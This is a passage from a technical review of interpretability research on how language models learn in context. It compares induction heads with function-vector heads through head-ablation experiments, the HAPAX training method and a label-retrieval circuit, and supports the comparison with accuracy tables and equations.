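In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, while removing those heads lowered it only to 72.5%. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on the pattern. The difference could also arise because a blocked head sends its attention elsewhere and may add misleading information, while a removed head contributes only a harmless average. Blocking an equal number of other positions in the same heads would show how much damage comes from redirected attention, but the experiment has no such control.

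The knockout stops the heads from reading any label, however they would have selected it, so it also doesn't test whether they find the right labels by matching tokens.

### Real labels and made-up labels

For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much the demonstrations helped:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{accuracy with ten demonstrations} - \text{accuracy with none}.$$

On SUBJ, a task of recognising sentences that express opinions, Llama-3-8B's few-shot benefit was $74.7 - 52.6 = 22.1$ points. Removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced this benefit by 64%, to $60.7 - 52.7 = 8.0$ points, while removing random heads reduced it by 12%.

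These percentages can mislead when the original benefit is small. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the benefit fell by 113%, but the demonstrations had raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 92.4% to 94.6%. Removing the heads lowered accuracy with ten demonstrations to 92.5%, so the model still did the task very well.

Removing the copying heads reduced accuracy more when the labels were made up. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten demonstrations and either meaningful labels or "Foo" and "Bar". ETHOS is a set of online comments, some of which contain hate speech.

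| | All heads | Without 1% induction | Without 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, "Positive" and "Negative" | 94.6% | 92.5% | 94.6% |
| SST-2, "Foo" and "Bar" | 94.0% | 70.7% | 93.0% |
| SUBJ, "Yes" and "No" | 74.7% | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| SUBJ, "Foo" and "Bar" | 69.8% | 49.7% | 65.2% |
| ETHOS, "Yes" and "No" | 80.2% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| ETHOS, "Foo" and "Bar" | 70.3% | 51.4% | 62.3% |

Induction heads seem to be most useful when the labels are made up, because a model can learn what a label like "Foo" means only from the prompt. If the label is "Positive", a model that has already learned the word can label a review without using the demonstrations. This pattern doesn't hold for every task, however. With made-up labels, removing induction heads lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy by 18 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but by less than 1 point on SST-2.

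### Heads that carry the task

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival, the function-vector heads. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models (2023), four GPT-2 models (2019) and Llama 2 7B (2023). To find function-vector heads, they followed the method of Todd and colleagues:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average the output of each head.
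2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that "hot → cold, big → small" becomes "hot → small, big → cold". The prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Record how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

Let $\tilde{p}$ be a shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $\bar{a}_h$ the average output of head $h$ on intact prompts. The head's score is

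$$S_h = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, h \text{ outputs } \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})\right].$$

A high score means the head's output alone contains enough information about the task to partly repair a broken prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to each one, so a head that only copies a particular earlier token should score poorly, at least when the answers vary from prompt to prompt.

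In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both the function-vector score and the induction score. In the other models, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. The function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers than the induction heads. Still, the two kinds were more alike than would be expected by chance. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

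The way induction heads and function-vector heads develop during training helps explain their resemblance. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first scored highly on induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that copying is a simpler skill that helps a model learn the more complex one. The conjecture doesn't explain the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

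They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to find the function-vector heads. Each prompt had ten demonstrations. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was larger in bigger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

This last result is hard to interpret because the two kinds of head resemble each other, so a long list of induction heads also contains many function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads in place when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing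 random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly.

This is strong evidence that much of these models' few-shot ability doesn't depend on heads that specialise in copying. The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how much a head helps produce correct answers on few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Exclusion could also understate the role of copying if some of the protected heads build the function vector by copying information from the demonstrations.

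### Why do the results conflict?

Yin and Steinhardt say earlier work reached a different conclusion because it used a different measure, ignored the overlap between the two kinds of head, and in some cases studied only small models.

Which heads matter more depends on the measure. In the tested models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction (copying) heads reduced few-shot accuracy less than removing function-vector heads did. Removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

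Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal and showed how it can arise. They repeated the removals with exclusion in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount on early and later tokens, while removing induction heads raised it increasingly along the text.

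If removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference stays the same, although the model has become worse throughout. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.15, although the loss rises less at both tokens than it did for the first group. The measure can therefore miss heads that are useful from early in the text onwards.

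This explains the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy. Model size can't explain that conflict either, since they tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which are larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt tested. Overlap is the only one of Yin and Steinhardt's three reasons that could still explain it.

Overlap is a plausible explanation, because Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed also carried function vectors. But it can't explain much of the drop if Llama-3-8B resembles the seven models with no head in both top groups. In those models, excluding function-vector heads doesn't change which heads are removed unless more than the top 2% are removed, and removing only 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by 31.6 points. Calculating function-vector scores for those ten or so heads would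 show whether any of them also carry function vectors.

How a model is built also affects the balance. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a grown model and a looped one. The grown model went from four layers to 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating a block of its middle layers. The looped model ran its text through the same eight-layer block twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

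Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models, in agreement with Yin and Steinhardt. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original layers, and ten of them came from two. Duplicating layers had multiplied the heads that copied early in training. Each kind of model had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The results do show that a model's size doesn't determine how important copying is.

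### Does the answer already appear in the prompt?

Comparing the two sets of tasks suggests another explanation for the conflict, though neither study tests it. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label has already appeared several times, while most of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt list require the model to produce a word that no demonstration contains. The examples of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks in this table are made up.

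| Task | Last demonstration and query | Correct answer | Has it followed the same symbol before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter patterns (Crosbie and Shutova) | V S V S:Foo / J E J E: | Foo | Yes, several times |
| Opposites (Yin and Steinhardt) | hot → cold / big → | small | No |
| First item in a list (Yin and Steinhardt) | sofa, tiger, plum → sofa / river, spoon, cat → | river | No, it appears only in the query |

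An induction head that matches on the arrow in the second row would promote "cold", which is the wrong answer. Removing such heads should do little harm on that task and might help. On the letter task, the same kind of head promotes "Foo" and "Bar", one of which must be right.

The division isn't perfect, because Yin and Steinhardt's task list also includes film reviews and news topics, whose labels recur. Recurrence alone doesn't make induction heads important. "Positive" recurs as often as "Foo" in the SST-2 prompts, yet removing the heads lowered accuracy by 2 points with "Positive" and 23 with "Foo". The best candidate rule is that these heads matter when an answer recurs and the model can learn its meaning only from the prompt. To test this, researchers could remove the same heads from one model and compare tasks that differ only in whether the answers recur and whether their meanings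 are familiar.

Long sequences of random tokens fit this rule, because everything the model needs to predict has appeared before. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged the same tokens in several fixed orders and presented the orders in random succession. If the orders are "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", then "c" is followed by "a" in the second order and by "b" in the third, so the model has to use the tokens before "c" to choose.

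Removing all the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy to chance in the Qwen2.5 models (2024) with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and severely damaged it in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Some of the induction heads had learned during the prompt which earlier occurrence to follow, helped by heads that pass along information about the preceding tokens. When the researchers removed one of these helper heads, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed "c" before, but mostly lost the ability to pick the right ones.

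This partly explains how the model chooses between competing links, which token co-occurrence reinforcement does not explain. The model chooses by context, so how often two tokens have appeared together is not enough to predict the result. Saanum and colleagues caution that they did not test tasks with more abstract relationships.

Heads similar to induction heads can also help when the answer is new to the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a test in which every sum in the demonstrations is one too high, as in "3 + 4 = 8". With 16 demonstrations, the model gave the expected wrong answer 86% of the time. After the researchers removed six heads, it answered every sum correctly by the ordinary rules. None of the six was a function-vector head. The researchers propose that these heads work like induction heads but pass on the operation "add one" instead of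 a token. If so, heads can reuse an operation from earlier in a prompt without copying its tokens.

Function vectors and copying can also work together. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests this in Gemma 2-2B (2024) with the rule behind "cat sun cat", where the third word repeats the first. Without demonstrations, the model followed the rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector for the rule raised this to 86%, but when the researchers also disabled nine heads that retrieve the chosen word, it fell to 13%. The function vector supplied the rule, but other heads still had to retrieve "cat" from the prompt, so tasks like this one depend on both a task representation and copying.

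### What removing heads can hide

Backup heads could hide a head's importance in any of these experiments, and Olsson and colleagues warn that heads with similar functions may have masked each other in theirs. Crosbie and Shutova cite work that removed up to 70% of the attention heads in OPT-66B (2022) with little loss in performance on a range of tasks.

Backup by other heads could partly explain the finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones in larger models. When Yin and Steinhardt protected the function-vector heads from removal, they also protected heads with fairly high induction scores, which might have taken over some of the copying. They removed up to 20% of the heads, which leaves fewer heads to act as backups but damages the model more generally. Their main conclusion also held when they replaced the removed outputs with zeros or the outputs of other heads instead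 of averages.

Another problem is that some heads work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts paired two numbers with a letter, as in "3,5,A" and "1,2,B". A hidden rule, such as "the sum is greater than 7", determined the letter. Among the heads that responded to the labels in the demonstrations, some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it.

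Removing supporting and suppressing heads together can hide their separate effects, as happened in the smallest model. Wang measured the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. On one family of rules, zeroing the supporting heads' outputs lowered this difference by 0.25 nats, and zeroing the suppressing heads' outputs raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups barely changed it, so a researcher who had tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant to the task.

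Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points across the three models and two families of rules. Some of the models could barely do the tasks before the removal. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing between the two letters would give 50%. The heads' effects also varied by task, with one group suppressing the correct answer on one family of rules but supporting it when the task was to give opposites. An average over 19 tasks, like the one Yin and Steinhardt report, could therefore hide induction heads that help on some tasks and do harm on others.

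Crosbie and Shutova point out that disabling one part of a model can't rule out other mechanisms that contribute to the same ability, so even a large drop in accuracy doesn't show that only the removed heads matter. None of these experiments measures how much of the lost accuracy came from weaker links between tokens. To measure this, researchers would have to remove the same heads in both the random-token tests and the few-shot tasks, and check whether the models that lost the most reinforcement also lost the most accuracy.

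## Can in-context learning develop without training on copying?

Removing heads from a trained model shows what the model uses now, but not what it needed in order to learn. To find that out, researchers have to change the training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. If those heads must go through a copying stage, removing induction heads after training could do little harm even though few-shot learning would never have developed without them. Conversely, a model may use copying heads for a task only because it happens to have them, and might have learned the task another way if it had never developed them.

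### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, posted in November 2025 and revised in October 2026, does this with a training method called HAPAX. (Linguists call a word that occurs only once in a text a hapax legomenon.) The model reads ordinary text, including the repeats, but the loss skips every token that an induction head could have predicted. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the skipped positions are

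$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

In other words, the loss excludes a token if that token has followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. Here is the rule applied to a made-up sentence.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | red | car | passed | the | red | bus | near | the | red | car |
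| In the loss? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The loss skips the second and third "red" because "the red" has appeared before, and the last "car" because "red car" has. It keeps "bus" because "red bus" is new, and every "the" because "passed the" and "near the" are new pairs, even though the word recurs.

The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the design and settings of the Pythia models. HAPAX removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. So nearly a third of ordinary text repeats an earlier pair of tokens, which helps explain why induction heads form so reliably.

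Losing a third of the training signal could weaken a model for reasons unrelated to copying, so the researchers trained a control model with the same number of tokens skipped at random. They tested copying by giving each model 25 random tokens, followed by the first 24 again, and having it predict the 25th. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 93.7% with normal training, 93.5% with random skipping and 13.3% with HAPAX. So the loss of copying comes from which tokens HAPAX skips, not how many.

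As a side effect, the rule trains the model to avoid repeating a pair of tokens, which goes further than no longer encouraging it to copy. In the example, the loss includes "bus", where copying "car" would have been wrong, but skips the last "car", where copying could have been right. In any text, whenever a token counts toward the loss, the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of its predecessor are all wrong answers. The heads in the HAPAX model show signs of this avoidance. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, compared with two in the normal model.

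By the end of training, the model could still copy to some extent, but its accuracy on the random strings was 66% lower than the normal model's. One of its 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. The researchers suspect that previous-token heads form anyway, because they are useful for things like joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads can use the information they provide. In support of this, the researchers patched the output of an early layer in a partly trained model into a model with random weights, which raised the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122.

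Attempts to suppress copying more directly had failed. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by reading from a neighbouring position. When they reset every head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a smaller model developed three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn some way of copying as long as it lowers the loss.

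### Tasks that survive without copying

The researchers then tested both models with five demonstrations on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce the answer rather than find it in the query. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one still often appears in the demonstrations. The researchers therefore also ran a version using only demonstrations whose answers differed from the correct one. The table gives average accuracy.

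| Kind of task | Normal, usual prompts | HAPAX, usual prompts | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and capital letters (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms, synonyms and opposites (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
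| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With the usual prompts, HAPAX lowered the model's overall score by about one percentage point, and all of that drop came from the three sentence-level tasks. On the other 31 tasks, the HAPAX model did slightly better.

The best evidence that in-context learning can develop without training on copying comes from word-form tasks. The HAPAX model gave the past tense of a verb correctly 78.2% of the time and the plural of a noun 76.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the normal model. These scores were the same when the researchers excluded the answer from the demonstrations, so neither model was finding it there. Accuracy on most tasks was also higher with five demonstrations than with one, which shows that the models were using the prompt. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX.

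By contrast, the HAPAX model did much worse than the normal model on most extractive tasks, whose answer is in the query. When asked to repeat the first of three listed words, the normal model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. Accuracy at finding a person's name in a sentence was 72.0% for the normal model and 19.9% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model did comparably well on a few tasks that depend on meaning. It was slightly better at picking the abstract concept from a list of five words (52.2% against 45.3%), though much worse at picking the object from among concepts.

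Most of the abstractive scores are low. Both models scored below 15% on every translation task, and they scored 0.7% and 2.2% on opposites. The results show that HAPAX does not prevent the limited in-context learning that a small model can do. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters gave a similar result, with 25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for normal training.

### How much do repeated labels contribute?

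HAPAX hurt performance most on the sentence-level tasks, which are the closest to an ordinary few-shot benchmark. The table shows all three of these tasks and a fact task with only four possible answers.

| Task | Normal, usual prompts | HAPAX, usual prompts | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| News topics | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
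| Commonsense questions | 20.4% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| A musician's instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

Most of the normal model's score could come from giving a permitted answer, which is the part of few-shot performance that token reinforcement explains best. The model averaged 39.2%, while guessing between two sentiment labels, among four news topics and among five answer options would average about 32%. The HAPAX model often failed to give a permitted answer. On the question of which instrument a musician plays, the normal model's accuracy fell from 23.9% to zero when the demonstrations didn't include the right answer, so it seems to have been choosing among the instruments it had been shown.

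A score on one of these tasks therefore reflects both the ability to reuse a label and the ability to choose the right one, and in a model of this size most of the score comes from reusing labels. This agrees with Long and colleagues' finding that demonstrations help mainly by getting models to give recognisable answers.

However, excluding the answer from the demonstrations is a harsh test. In a two-label sentiment task, all five demonstrations then have the wrong label. A model could judge the sentiment correctly and still fail because it follows the majority label or doesn't know what the other label is called. The normal model's score of 2.7% shows that it depends strongly on labels it has seen, but not that it knows nothing about sentiment.

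The same prompts, which exclude the correct answer from the demonstrations, also favour the HAPAX model unfairly. In a few-shot prompt, the same formatting token comes before every label, so giving a label that has already appeared repeats a token-label pair, which HAPAX trains models to avoid. With the usual five demonstrations and two equally common labels, both labels appear in about 94% of prompts, so a model that avoids repeating them has neither label left to give. When the correct answer is excluded, only the wrong label appears, so avoiding it leaves the right one.

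The larger HAPAX model's results fit this explanation closely. Its accuracy on sentiment was 28.8% with the usual prompts and 86.7% when none of the demonstrations had the correct label. Better judgment of sentiment can't explain why hiding the correct label helps so much. A simple check would be to give the model five demonstrations that all have the correct label. It should do well if it judges sentiment and badly if it avoids labels it has seen.

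The HAPAX model's overall lead with answers excluded, 22.1% to 15.1%, is therefore partly due to the test itself. The past-tense and plural results are more trustworthy, because avoiding earlier answers may prevent some mistakes but isn't enough to form a plural correctly.

### Copying comes first, but not as a requirement

Olsson and colleagues suggested that the sudden appearance of induction heads marks the start of in-context learning. HAPAX makes this testable because it removes the sudden change. In two extra pairs of training runs, the token-loss difference of the normally trained models peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps. In the HAPAX models, the difference stayed near zero and then became negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token of a text worse than the 50th.

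With answers excluded, both kinds of model stayed below 3% on the abstractive few-shot tasks until step 3,000, then improved together. The jump in copying came well over a thousand steps earlier and had no visible effect on when few-shot ability appeared. When the researchers calculated the token-loss difference only from tokens that copying couldn't predict, it rose gradually in both models.

This is good evidence that abstractive learning neither starts with the jump nor requires it. But the main comparison used one run of each kind, and the two extra pairs ran on different hardware at a different numerical precision. Some copying also remained in every HAPAX model, so a weak form of it could still be necessary.

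The token-loss difference isn't a complete measure of copying either. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 162 million parameters and gave them a harder test. Each prompt contained 50 random strings followed by the start of one of them, and the model had to produce the next six tokens of that string. Accuracy surged at about 15 billion tokens of training, after the training loss had levelled off at 5 billion and their version of the token-loss difference had stopped changing at about 1.85 billion. They did not test few-shot tasks, so their result concerns only the timing of copying.

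### Copying an example or combining its parts

In most few-shot tasks, a model that copies from a similar demonstration and a model that works out the rule can give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which the two give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. Suppose "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt gives these examples:

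- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
- big one zud = zud-or-um

The query is "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings of the closest example will write "wug-or-um".

Six of 17 models gave the copied form at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B (2023) copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B (2025) combined the endings correctly.

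To follow the change during training, Yang and colleagues used attention knockout on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B (2024). Let $m$ be the log-probability of the correct form minus that of the copied form. They blocked the answer position from attending either to the misleading ending (-um in the closest example) or to the requested word ("many" in the query), and compared how far each block moved $m$:

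$$D = |\Delta m_{\text{misleading ending}}| - |\Delta m_{\text{requested word}}|.$$

A positive average means that the misleading ending has more influence on the answer. In OLMo-2-7B, the average turned negative between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. But the model did not beat chance at choosing among four forms until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and did not write the correct form unaided in 15% of cases until about 3.6 trillion. This delay may be specific to word endings, because in a version with short codes, the influence shifted and accuracy rose at about the same time.

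They also tried to force the change by suppressing copying. They trained a late checkpoint of SmolLM2-360M (2025) for about a billion more tokens while penalising ten attention heads that favoured the copied form. The penalty reduced these heads' attention from the answer position to the misleading ending from over 0.3 to less than 0.01. The copied form still had about 56% of the combined probability, and the model never wrote the correct form.

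Disabling induction heads had a similarly limited effect. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads with outputs from other prompts raised accuracy on the second ending from 18% to 49% when the model was given the rest of the word. Copying by these heads had evidently interfered with the task. But when the model had to write the whole word, its accuracy rose only from 5% to 11%.

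Practice worked much better. When documents that define endings and then give exercises that require them made up 3% of the extra training text, SmolLM2-1.7B wrote the correct form 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% after the same amount of ordinary text. Passages that only contained definitions did not have this effect. The skill carried over to versions of the task with codes or Quechua endings, but it did not improve performance on other tasks that involve combining rules.

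These experiments are weaker evidence than HAPAX on whether in-context learning needs copying. The penalty began after 2.5 trillion tokens of normal training, when any early benefit of copying would already have occurred. The correct answer also consists of pieces that appear in the prompt, so a model that combines "-or" and "-nak" still has to retrieve both. The study does show that a model can stop copying the closest example without learning to do anything better.

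### Training for induction directly

If a limited ability to copy were holding back in-context learning, extra practice at copying should help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by placing short copying exercises before some of the natural training texts. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same string again. Half of the texts had an exercise before them at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions repeated the string in reverse or mixed the two kinds of exercise. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of computation.

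The table gives average accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list.

| Parameters | Natural text only | With copying exercises | With reversed strings | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 500 million | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

Adding copying exercises with random strings to the training text lowered the average score on the 19 simple tasks at every model size. This is surprising because ten of those tasks require choosing an item from a list in the query, the kind of task on which HAPAX hurt performance. The billion-parameter model chose the first of three items correctly 69.4% of the time after training on natural text alone and 52.4% with the exercises. On 14 standard benchmarks, the exercises made almost no difference.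 The largest model scored 23.9% with them and 24.2% without them.

Sabry and Belz conclude that a model can have more induction heads without relying on them more. In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers. In the billion-parameter models, however, natural text alone produced stronger induction heads than training with the exercises did, and more of them (12 versus six). The largest gap in accuracy was at this size, where the exercises failed to increase induction, so it can't show that extra induction is useless.

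The exercises also replaced some natural text, and the models trained on them were worse at predicting natural text. That alone could explain part of the lower scores.

Experiments that removed heads give some support to their conclusion. Removing the strongest induction heads from the billion-parameter models lowered the score on the simple tasks by a relative 19.5% in the model trained on natural text alone and 14.5% in the one also trained on the exercises. Removing random heads lowered the scores by only 4.0% and 2.6%. Results from the smallest models are too noisy to add much, since removing random heads from the one trained on natural text raised its score by 17%.

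### What depends on learned copying

Repeating an unfamiliar string and picking out an item by its position both depend heavily on training that favours copying. The tendency to answer with a label from the demonstrations very probably does too, although HAPAX may exaggerate this dependence by training models to avoid such labels. A model needs this tendency to score well on most classification benchmarks, so a loss of copying can look like a loss of in-context learning.

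Forming a plural or a past tense from a few demonstrations does not depend on training on copying to the same degree. The same seems true of recalling a country's capital, where the HAPAX model scored 42.3% and the normal model 29.6%. Models must learn to pick up these tasks largely from text that doesn't repeat exact pairs of tokens. Parallel structures, which share a template but not their words, are a plausible source, since most of them remain in the HAPAX loss. Token co-occurrence reinforcement could still help these models notice that the demonstrations share a format. But weakening the model's main mechanism for this reinforcement left its ability to produce new answers intact, so that ability is unlikely to be based on reinforcement between repeated tokens.

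## How does a model label an input it has never seen?

To label a new sentence, the model can copy the right label from the prompt, but it first has to work out which label is right. The hardest case for the repetition account is a prompt in which two made-up labels appear equally often and the new sentence shares no informative words with any demonstration. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) gives a similar example.

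| Sentence | Label after the arrow |
|---|---|
| My soup arrived cold | bar |
| We had a lovely evening together | foo |
| Never eating there again | ? |

After a dozen lines like these, a model answers "bar". The arrow has come before "foo" and "bar" equally often, and no word in the query appears in either demonstration shown, so counting which tokens have appeared together favors neither label.

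Gao and Gao traced how Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B (both 2025) and Llama-3.2-3B (2024), all without instruction training, break the tie. Some of their prompts are easier than this one. In one set, "kludom trolom blidom" gets one label and "tratak grodak gridak" the other, so a model could match the word endings. Even the prompt about omelettes, pancakes and a steak contains a clue, because both food sentences and the query begin with "The", while the other two sentences do not. Tests on varied natural sentences are therefore the best evidence for the hard case.

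### Storing a class beside each label

In the restaurant example, the process has four steps:

1. At the token "bar", about twenty attention heads in the middle layers attend back to the sentence about the soup. They add its class (a complaint) to the residual stream, which now holds both the label and the class.
2. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence, which is also a complaint.
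3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the class stored at each label. They attend most to the labels that match and collect them. Gao and Gao call these the reader heads.
4. Heads in the last six layers and some late multilayer perceptrons turn what the readers collected into a higher probability for "bar".

A reader head works like an induction head, except that it matches a sentence's class instead of a token. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) had already outlined a similar process, in which the model merges each demonstration with its label token and later retrieves the label. Gao and Gao also describe what each label position holds and which heads use it.

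The margin measures how strongly the model prefers the right label. It is the right label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

To separate the stored class from the stored label, they built pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and patched activations from one prompt into the other. A position's key determines how much attention a head gives it, and its value is the information the head takes from it. If a label position stores the class in its keys and the label in its values, changing a sentence should affect the output through the keys, and changing a label should affect it through the values. The table shows the change in Qwen3-4B's margin, in nats.

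| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Patching only the keys of eight readers | Patching only their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The results match the prediction. The eight readers account for only part of each effect because many heads contribute to it. Patching the values at the label positions throughout layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the label exchange.

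As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with a different one of the same class and length. This changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the answer depends on the sentence's class rather than its particular words. The evidence for this is weaker in the other two models, where replacing a sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by just 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 nats in Llama.

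The model can store only a class that it already recognises. When the labels depended on the third letter of a word or on whether a quantity was odd or even, Qwen never learned the rule, however many demonstrations it was given. Gao and Gao then added the missing class signal to the label positions and the query by hand, and accuracy on the odd-or-even prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could use the class once it was there. The model gets the pairing of labels with classes from the prompt, but its ability to tell complaints from compliments comes from training.

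### A gate that opens when a label repeats

Repetition plays a part in this circuit, but not through token co-occurrence reinforcement. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

Extra demonstrations supply more evidence of every kind, so these figures alone don't show that repetition matters. It is more telling that the model can retrieve a label that has appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeat. This suggests that repetition strengthens more than the repeated token, since otherwise a label that had appeared once would gain nothing from repeats of the others.

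Gao and Gao also compared prompts with the same four sentences and query but different labels. One version used "foo, bar, bar, foo" and the other "foo, bar, vex, baz". When no label repeated, Qwen answered with one of the prompt's labels only 10% of the time.

Changing the labels in this way removes repetition, but it also makes the correct label ambiguous. In the second version, "foo" and "baz" both follow sentences about food, so either is a defensible label for a new sentence about steak. Prompts with one demonstration per class don't have this ambiguity, yet accuracy on them was still only about 20%.

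In Gao and Gao's explanation, sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 of Qwen attend from each label to earlier copies of it and mark the label's position as a repeat. Other heads in layers 20 to 23 average these marks over all the labels and add the result at the final arrow. This signal, the gate, changes how the reader heads divide their attention.

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to attend somewhere. In these models, most of the unused attention goes to the first position in the prompt, known as the attention sink. The gate signal lowers the score of the sink. Suppose a prompt has $N$ labels, $n$ of which match the query's class. If a matching label has a score of $L$, any other label a score of zero and the sink a score of $S$, the share of attention on the matching labels is

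$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{S}},$$

where $r$ is the combined weight of all other positions. The next table uses made-up values, with four labels, two of them matching, $L = 1$ and $r = 1$.

| | Sink score | Attention on the sink | On matching labels | On other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closed | 4 | 87% | 9% | 3% |
| Gate open | 1 | 24% | 49% | 18% |

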